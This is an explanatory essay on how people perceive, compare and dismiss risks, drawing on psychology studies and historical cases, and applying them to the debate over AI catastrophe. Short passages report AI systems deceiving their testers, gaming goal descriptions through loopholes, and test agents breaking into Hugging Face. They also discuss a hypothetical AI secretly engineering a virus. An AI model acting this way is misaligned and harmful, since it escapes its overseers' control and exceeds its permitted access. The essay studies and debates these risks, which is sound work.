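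## What draws attention to a risk, and whether worries compete

How much attention a risk gets depends on how frightening it feels, how easily people can think of examples and what else is in the news, and none of these closely follows the risk's probability or severity. Many people assume that worry is limited, so that alarm about one danger must reduce concern about others. This assumption underlies the complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.

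### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978, a team that included the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also rated characteristics such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. Slovic later found the same two dimensions in a set of 81 hazards. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) discusses this later finding.

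One dimension is dread, which is high for hazards that could be catastrophic and that people feel unable to control their exposure to, such as fallout from nuclear weapons. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new or that could harm people without their noticing, such as radiation. Dread is more strongly connected with how risky people think a hazard is. In one of the group's studies, league members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, although they expected it to kill the fewest people in an average year.

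These ratings aren't necessarily a mistake, since people who fear nuclear power are mostly thinking of an unusually bad year. But dread can make an improbable risk seem large, and familiarity can make a risk seem small without reducing the danger. Weber thinks familiarity helps explain why technical experts see nuclear power as much less risky than the public does.

The two dimensions have held up fairly well. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people online about 24 activities, including newer worries such as fake news. The same two dimensions appeared in the average ratings, but had only modest support in individuals' ratings. Dread and unfamiliarity may therefore be better at explaining which technologies the public fears most than which ones a particular person fears most. Participants also tended to see the activities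 they thought most beneficial as the least risky, possibly because a general liking or dislike for a technology shapes both judgements.

### Vivid examples

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine cases of it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. The best-known evidence that it distorts views of danger is in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), for which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from about 40 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when the reverse was true.

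Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. People also exaggerated some causes compared with others that were equally common. Many later writers concluded that sensational news makes people overestimate dramatic deaths. According to the Technical University of Munich (2024), this became one of the most settled findings in the field, even though it can be traced back to Lichtenstein's study alone, which did not test the pattern statistically. Pachur re-examined the evidence in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* (2024).

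The news covers causes of death far out of proportion to how many people they kill. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares causes of death in the US in 2023 with those mentioned in news articles. *What do we die of?* (2025), in the Catalan newspaper Ara, summarises the figures. Terrorism caused less than 0.001% of deaths but received 18% of the *New York Times*'s coverage of causes of death, while heart disease caused 29% of deaths and received 4.1%. Homicide caused less than 1% of deaths and received 52% of such coverage on Fox News.

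If Pachur is right, people can read this news every day and still have a reasonable idea of what kills their neighbours. But the coverage could influence which risks they talk about and which ones politicians feel they have to address.

### Neglect of probability and of numbers

Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to how likely a harm is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. Other students, who faced losing $20 instead of a shock, would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which was much closer to the expected loss.

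In a 2002 article, *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein argued that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people think about the bad outcome and not its probability, and then demand more regulation than the risk justifies. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. After a plain description, the median answer was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. After a description of how painful the cancer was, the median was $100 for both. The groups were small, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

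One of Rottenstreich and Hsee's other experiments has not replicated. They offered 40 students a choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When students were certain to get their choice, 70% took the money, but when they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 65% preferred the kiss. Many Labs 2, a replication project published in 2018, gave about 7,000 people this choice and did not find this reversal. The general effect is therefore less certain than its fame suggests, though the result doesn't refute the shock experiment, which used a different method.

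People also sometimes ignore small risks altogether. Weber mentions homeowners on flood plains who don't buy flood insurance even when the government subsidises it. She suggests that people may exaggerate a small probability when they dread the outcome and treat it as zero when they don't. If so, two dangers with the same small probability and the same expected loss could attract very different amounts of attention.

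The size of the harm can also have surprisingly little effect. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Separate groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. People probably imagined one bird soaked in oil and based their offers on how that made them feel.

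Later surveys have found less extreme results. The economist Richard Carson reviewed tests of this kind in 1997 and found that most detected some effect of scale. But people rarely pay ten times as much to save ten times as many. Studies have also found that people respond to the proportion of lives saved. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked students how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year, but 100,000, about 11 times as many, if it killed 290,000.

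### Whether there is a finite pool of worry

Weber's "finite pool of worry" is the idea that people have only so much capacity for worry. Her main evidence is an experiment by Hansen and colleagues with Argentine farmers, who rated their worries from 0 to 10 while making decisions about an imaginary farm. In the second of two scenarios, they received a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although nothing about the political situation had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about the climate tended to worry less about politics, with correlations of about −0.5.

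The Covid-19 pandemic provided a much larger test. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Participants rated the seriousness of climate change in four ways. Three of the ratings did not change significantly, and the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Participants became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

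But people did talk about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064% from March to August 2020.

The panel had no survey just before the pandemic, which is a weakness. Youth climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires all took place between the two surveys, so concern might have risen during 2019 and then fallen back. Evensen and colleagues consider this possibility but find no significant link between hearing about such events and changes in a person's views. Another weakness is that the questions were about how serious climate change is, and someone can worry less about a problem while still thinking it is serious.

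In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, asked directly about worry in the US, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It reports the same pattern for terrorism, a risk largely unrelated to Covid-19. People whose worry about Covid-19 increased also tended to become more worried about climate change. The researchers conclude that attention may be finite but there is little evidence that worry is.

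Some studies suggest that worries do compete. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes one that found less fear and anger in tweets about climate change as Covid-19 cases rose, which the researchers took as support for a finite pool. But people may have posted less angrily about climate change because they were busy with Covid-19, so the tweets could reflect a change in attention rather than worry. Attention may also affect worry. In experiments that CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes, simply directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more serious. A long period of neglect might therefore eventually reduce worry, even if a few months did not.

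War should be an even harder test of whether worries compete. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainian adults in September and October 2023, about 19 months into Russia's full-scale invasion. Participants rated the war's impact on their lives from 0 to 10, and 52% gave it a 10. They also said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years. Among those who rated the war's impact 10, 56% were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44% of those who rated it 5 or less. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great among those who rated the impact 10 as among those who rated it 5 or less.

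That does not show that the war made Ukrainians more worried about the climate. Błaszczyk and Dyczek have no data from before the invasion, and the people the war affected most may have been more anxious already. Some people also give high answers to every question. Participants who rated the war's impact between 6 and 9 were no more worried about the weather than those who rated it lower, so worry did not rise steadily with the rated impact. The study still counts against the strongest version of the finite pool, in which the people with the most to fear from a war would have little worry left for anything else.

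Other wartime evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment in which reminders of Covid-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, and another in which the war did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research that found that people worried less about climate change during armed conflicts.

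An American experiment from April 2020 suggests how both sides could be partly right. Ann Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, randomly assigned people to a survey about either climate change or the coronavirus. At the end, 800 of them saw the same list of six research programmes, three for each danger, and ticked the ones they wanted the government to fund. People who had just answered questions about climate change supported an average of 1.00 of the three climate programmes, while those who had answered questions about the virus supported 0.61. So bringing one danger to mind shifted support towards it. But people who supported more pandemic programmes also tended to support more climate programmes, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for political views.

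### Headlines about AI catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether worries about AI compete with each other. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the US, the second had 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK, and the third had 4,800 in the US. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between the groups that read them.

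Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group's.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
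| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they adjusted the P-values to allow for results that arise by chance.

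Only one of the differences in the last six rows is negative, though all six should be if headlines about catastrophe distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower, a result just short of the usual standard for significance. This drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. The clearest effect on views of present harms was in the first experiment, where reading about catastrophe led people to see AI as more capable of causing such harms.

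Participants thought AI's present harms were considerably more likely than extinction, although dread would lead one to expect extinction to be the public's main worry about AI. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of existential and present harms about the same. Some may have rated extinction lower because it seemed unlikely, although the question asked them to assume that the outcome had occurred. The scale also stopped at 10, so someone who gave misinformation an 8 had little room to show how much worse human extinction would be. Either way, these ratings are no substitute for estimates of severity, and the bird study suggests that a question about money might not have produced a much larger gap between the two kinds of harm.

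The experiments measured the effect of a few headlines immediately after people read them, so they can't show what years of news coverage do. People who had heard many warnings about AI by 2024 might also have reacted little to five more. And someone using a rating scale can raise one answer without lowering any other, while a finance minister with a fixed budget can spend more on one risk only by spending less on something else.

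### Money, staff and agendas

Hoes and Gilardi's results therefore don't settle the dispute about distraction. People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased software, but a civil servant can't spend the same hours working on both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

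The pandemic shows why it is important to distinguish public concern about a risk from the money spent on it. British people's concern about climate change hardly fell, but according to Bostrom and colleagues, governments had begun to cut their budgets for other global risks, including climate change, as the economic damage from the pandemic became clear.

There is little evidence on whether worries about AI compete with each other, and it is mixed. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered topics related to existential risk, and the other covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Funding for some groups working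 on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the public statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years.

We can't tell from these cases what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. The group might have received even more, or the warnings might have made funders more interested in AI of every kind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and the faster development then made people worry more about extinction.

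How strongly two risks compete for money or staff also depends on where those resources come from. If a donor who cares only about extinction starts a new fund, work on discrimination loses no money directly, though the two fields may still compete for researchers. If a regulator with 50 staff moves ten of them to study dangerous capabilities, its other work loses a fifth of its staff until it can hire more. The move could still be an improvement if those ten people achieve more in the new job than they would have in the old one.

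### What surveys about AI can show

Surveys in 2026 suggest that people's estimates of the danger from AI can change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event, which included a talk and a conversation that presented two sides. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more.

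The audience had chosen to attend, so the figures don't represent the public. The researchers interpret the change as people updating their beliefs, because those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident. But the correlation was only 0.29, and a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern even with unsound arguments. An estimate that rises by 20 percentage points at a single event isn't a firm basis for deciding how much to spend.

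Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) notes that most research on attitudes to AI looks at relationships between variables across a whole sample, and so can miss groups with different combinations of worries. An average concern of 5 out of 10 could mean that everyone is mildly worried, or that half the people are terrified and half are indifferent. A government would probably want to respond differently in the two cases.

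People who are very concerned about a risk also don't necessarily want much done about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Trippenbach and several co-authors work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI policy, but their explanation fits the evidence that people can worry about a danger without giving it much attention.

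Judging whether public concern is proportionate requires comparing it with the expected loss and with what a response could achieve. Suppose 70% of people say in a poll that they are "very concerned" about AI. Some may think a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, while others may put it at 1% and think that is high enough to worry about. Some may be thinking of extinction and others of losing their jobs. The answer also doesn't show what they would give up to reduce the danger. A pollster could learn more by asking for a probability over a stated period and for the largest tax rise people would accept to halve that probability. Even then, Sunstein's arsenic experiment suggests that people who fear the outcome might name the same sum for risks that differ tenfold.

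## How serious risks come to be dismissed

People in charge sometimes fail to respond to a serious risk even after seeing the evidence. In the well-documented cases, they usually had a reason for waiting that sounded sensible at the time.

### Demanding proof of harm

In 1924, several American workers died of lead poisoning while making tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive. The US Surgeon General called a conference the next year, where some health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the industry, replied that the industry would give up the additive if anyone demonstrated an actual danger, but not because of fears. A committee then examined about 250 people over a few months, found no grounds for a ban and asked for more research as use of the additive grew. The government left most of that research to the industry, and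 Kehoe's laboratory dominated it for decades. The US began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. As leaded petrol disappeared, the average lead level in young children's blood fell by more than three quarters in under twenty years.

Asking for evidence of a risk is reasonable, but it becomes a way of dismissing the risk if nobody independent is looking for any, or if the harm takes longer to appear than the study lasts. For example, a few months of tests on adults could not detect slow damage to children.

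In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration put the burden of proof on the producer of thalidomide, refusing to approve the drug until the company provided better evidence of safety. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. The same caution about a good drug would have led to deaths, so Kelsey's success doesn't prove that the burden should always fall on the producer.

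### Reading a near miss as reassurance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. All seven crew members died. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) recounts in *Big bang, low bar* that engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?", and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

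The managers had become overconfident because the shuttle had returned safely from several earlier flights on which hot gas damaged the seals. On one flight, the gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through, which officials described as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

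NASA's management told the commission that it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 flights. Engineers whom Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last flight, and even at the engineers' figure the chance of 24 safe flights was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 79%.

At the management's figure, the chance of that many safe flights was almost 100%. The safe flights therefore did little to show which estimate was right, but the damaged seals were strong evidence for the engineers' estimate. Two of the shuttle programme's 135 flights ended in disaster.

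The second was *Columbia*, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth. Fuel tanks had shed foam on more than 80% of the earlier flights with usable pictures. Because those flights had all landed safely, managers had come to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of whom worked for NASA, judged a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. They all read the same account of the manager's decisions, but each was told that the mission had either succeeded, failed, or survived a fault by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much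 lower after the failure. In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone was given the same odds of damage.

Later work with Matthew Cronin found that a near miss can also make people more careful. People became less interested in insurance when they heard that an earlier hurricane had left their house untouched, but more interested when they heard how close it had come to causing serious damage. An organisation can use this finding by recording how close each incident came to disaster and what prevented it.

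### Ridicule and interest

Until the mid-1990s, astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids complained of a "giggle factor". The subject sounded like science fiction, so officials were reluctant to fund it and scientists risked looking foolish. Then, in July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks, the largest about as big as the Earth. By 1998, NASA had a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and at first it spent a few million dollars a year on the search. Astronomers have now found most of them, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

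Ridicule discourages people from studying a question without providing any evidence about the answer. Price sees something similar in a 2023 *Nature* editorial that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk from AI with serious discussion of actual risks. Price notes that leading AI scientists were among those warning of the danger, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule it out.

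Commercial and political interests can have the same effect. From the late 1980s, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe although cattle were dying of BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and 178 people in the UK have died of it. The public inquiry, which reported in 2000, found that the government had believed the risk was remote and had not deliberately lied, but was so preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction that it reassured people too much.

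In the debate over AI risk, each side accuses the other of having a commercial interest. *Nature*'s editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replies that many who want faster AI development are very rich people and companies who would profit from it. Both accusations may be true, and they are reasons to check a person's claims more carefully, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

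### When prevention works

Successful prevention can make a threat look imaginary afterwards. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300–600 billion checking and repairing their systems. On 1 January 2000 almost nothing serious happened, and many people concluded the problem had been a hoax.

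The Y2K bug was real, and some of the faults that people missed caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and sent 154 of them incorrect results from Down's syndrome screening. But people dispute how much of the preventive work was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of it was not. Countries such as Italy had prepared far less than Australia, Britain or the US, as had many small businesses and schools, yet they also had few serious problems. On this view, most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

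Defenders of the Y2K repairs, such as Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Deloitte's Y2K work, point to the many faults that testing uncovered. They add that countries that started late relied less on computers, or benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made. The faults were real, although Thomas had a professional stake in the work.

Both sides may be right about different parts of the spending. A bank that could not calculate interest for a week would have been in serious trouble, and so would its customers. Repairing its central systems in advance was probably well worth the money, but checking every office fax machine probably wasn't. We can't tell which spending was worthwhile from the quiet New Year alone. Better evidence would be a record of the faults that engineers found, what each would have stopped from working, and how long a repair would have taken afterwards.

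### How far "unlikely" is an answer

Price's rule, "Big bang, low bar", is that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price starts by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Hospital emergency rooms send many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a wasted test. Criminal courts, by contrast, risk acquitting guilty people because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price argues that if wrongly ignoring a risk could kill everyone, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to ignore it. Saying "It probably won't happen" does not meet that burden, because people who want to investigate the risk may agree.

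Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Governments work hard to prevent accidents that kill a few hundred people, so this standard is not absurdly cautious.

The rule justifies research at much lower levels of risk than it justifies restrictions. Suppose a $100 million research programme has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a cheap way to halve the risk of extinction, and a halt to AI development would also halve it but cost $10 trillion in lost benefits. Counting only the lives of Americans, at $10 million each, the research is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 170,000, and the halt is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 170. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 could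 therefore consistently support the research and oppose the halt. At Price's limit of 1 in 10 million, the research would be worth only $1.7 million.

The low bar also applies to the catastrophic side effects of a restriction, such as a pandemic that people could not stop because they had halted AI. Price's paper recommends a research community that works on both immediate and long-term risks, and doesn't argue for a halt.

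Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on predicted harms, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't oppose all such measures. They rate export controls on computer chips as modest, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. This position is compatible with Price's, since both a sceptic who refuses to investigate and an advocate who wants a ban should have to justify their position.

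### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the most developed case for limited concern about AI catastrophe. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a normal technology, meaning that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not consider it trivial, and compare it to electricity.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing new AI methods from building useful products, deciding to use them and slowly changing organisations in response. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

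They make a separate argument about safety. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its users' intentions on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until they made further measurements. They don't expect anyone to give an AI power over important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and they think a system that takes orders too literally would fail long before that. They regard a system deceiving its testers as an engineering problem, and think the main defences should be outside the model, for example in better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

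They therefore favour early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of incidents. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and a single leak could defeat the policy. They admit that some of their recommendations, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change course.

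In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. They said that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, but that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong.

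Their more recent statements give recursive self-improvement a larger role. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps from recursive self-improvement, though he was "not particularly losing sleep over it". In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new organisation that will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

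Other evidence suggests that self-improvement may have started. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that AI does much better on tasks whose answers are easy to check than on open-ended ones. That reply will be much weaker if reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers.

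The normal-technology view has two other weak points. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their essay also aims to describe the median outcome. A forecast can be right about the median and still leave a large chance that events will go faster or worse, and a government most needs to know about that chance when the possible loss is extreme. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism, accepts that none of the arguments for it is decisive and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

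### Bengio's replies

Bengio, who chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, answers various arguments for not worrying about AI. His basic reply is that nobody knows how to make an AI smarter than humans behave as its developers intend. With so much at stake, people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about.

Some people dismiss the risks of AI because they think it only predicts the next word or lacks true intelligence. Bengio answers that the danger depends on what a system can do and what goals it has, however it works inside. Others think human-level AI is decades away. He points out that he and most other AI researchers had not expected ChatGPT's abilities for decades, and that laws and treaties also take years to put in place. An AI would not need every human ability to be dangerous. If it matched the best AI researchers, a company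 could run hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up AI progress enormously.

Others trust companies to build only safe AI. Bengio replies that profit and public safety can diverge, as they did with fossil fuels and thalidomide. He also points out that developers give an AI a goal and only an approximate description of what it must not do. This works when the goal is easy to reach within those limits, but when it is hard, the AI has to search for a solution and may find one that obeys the words of the description but not its purpose, much as lawyers find loopholes in tax law.

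Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He agrees that such estimates are not enough on their own to set policy. He tells people who fear delaying AI's benefits that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a little later if that avoids a serious risk of losing everything. Whether the delay is worth it depends on its length and the size of the risk, since people with cancer would die in the meantime.

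These replies work best against people who see no problem at all, and less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to spend heavily on defences. Their main disagreement with Bengio is over whether defences outside the model could stop a highly capable AI. Bengio worries that such an AI could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker, such as releasing a virus it had engineered in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control access to these. Security experts could test part of this now by trying to get past the controls with an AI's help, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A failed attempt would be reassuring about that AI, but less so about a much more capable one.

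### Telling dismissal from disagreement

Asking someone how likely they think a harm is, why, and what finding would change their mind often shows whether they are a reasoned sceptic or are dismissing the risk. The probability can be a rough range, but the finding should be something that could plausibly turn up before the disaster. The Thiokol managers could not have answered any of these questions well. Their engineers had a reason for their concern and could have named a finding that would change their minds, such as tests in which cold seals worked properly.

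Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability because they think such numbers are unreliable, but they give detailed reasons. They have also made predictions that could prove wrong, including that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. They are not dismissing the risk, though a government could fairly ask them how far from the median it should plan.

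Newport (2026) states in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". Newport argues that nobody knows how to build it and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Newport also calls recursive self-improvement a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, but an idea's age is not evidence against it. A reader could ask how much automated AI research would cast doubt on Newport's claim.

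In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance that, before 2029, AI will improve so quickly that it becomes more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, and they agreed that either figure calls for serious planning. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects full automation around 2040, but thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

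## How fear leads to overreaction or to inaction

Panic can lead to overreaction or inaction, and treating one can worsen the other. Reassurance may persuade a frightened traveller to fly instead of driving 600 miles, but it gives a frightened smoker another reason not to quit.

### Driving instead of flying in 2001

After terrorists hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001, Americans flew less. Passenger miles were 20% lower in October than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2006) estimated how many people died because they drove instead.

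Before the September 11 attacks, the miles Americans drove were growing by 0.9% a year. For the 12 months afterward, they were about 3% higher than a year before, and then growth fell back to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips, the increase was 5.2% in the first three months. Gigerenzer compared the fatal crashes in each of the 12 months with the average for 1996–2000, adjusted for slightly higher numbers in early 2001, and found 1,505 more than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that comes to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four flights.

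The figure is uncertain, as Gigerenzer acknowledges, because nobody recorded who had driven to avoid flying. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of an earlier version of the estimate, asks whether the estimate rests on the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. Other researchers used different baselines and got higher numbers, up to 2,300 deaths. Fear may not explain all of them. New security checks made flying slower, and deaths per mile driven also rose, so stress may have made people drive worse. But driving increased most in states with plenty of highway per inhabitant, as one would expect if people were replacing flights.

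The death toll alone doesn't prove that the travellers overreacted, because they could not know that there would be no more hijackings. Gigerenzer cites a calculation that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking one nonstop flight, which makes a 600-mile drive about as dangerous as 50 flights. A flight normally carried a risk of death of roughly 1 in 13 million, and US airlines operated about 25,000 flights a day. For the drive to be safer, terrorists would have had to destroy an airliner every week or two, which few people can have expected.

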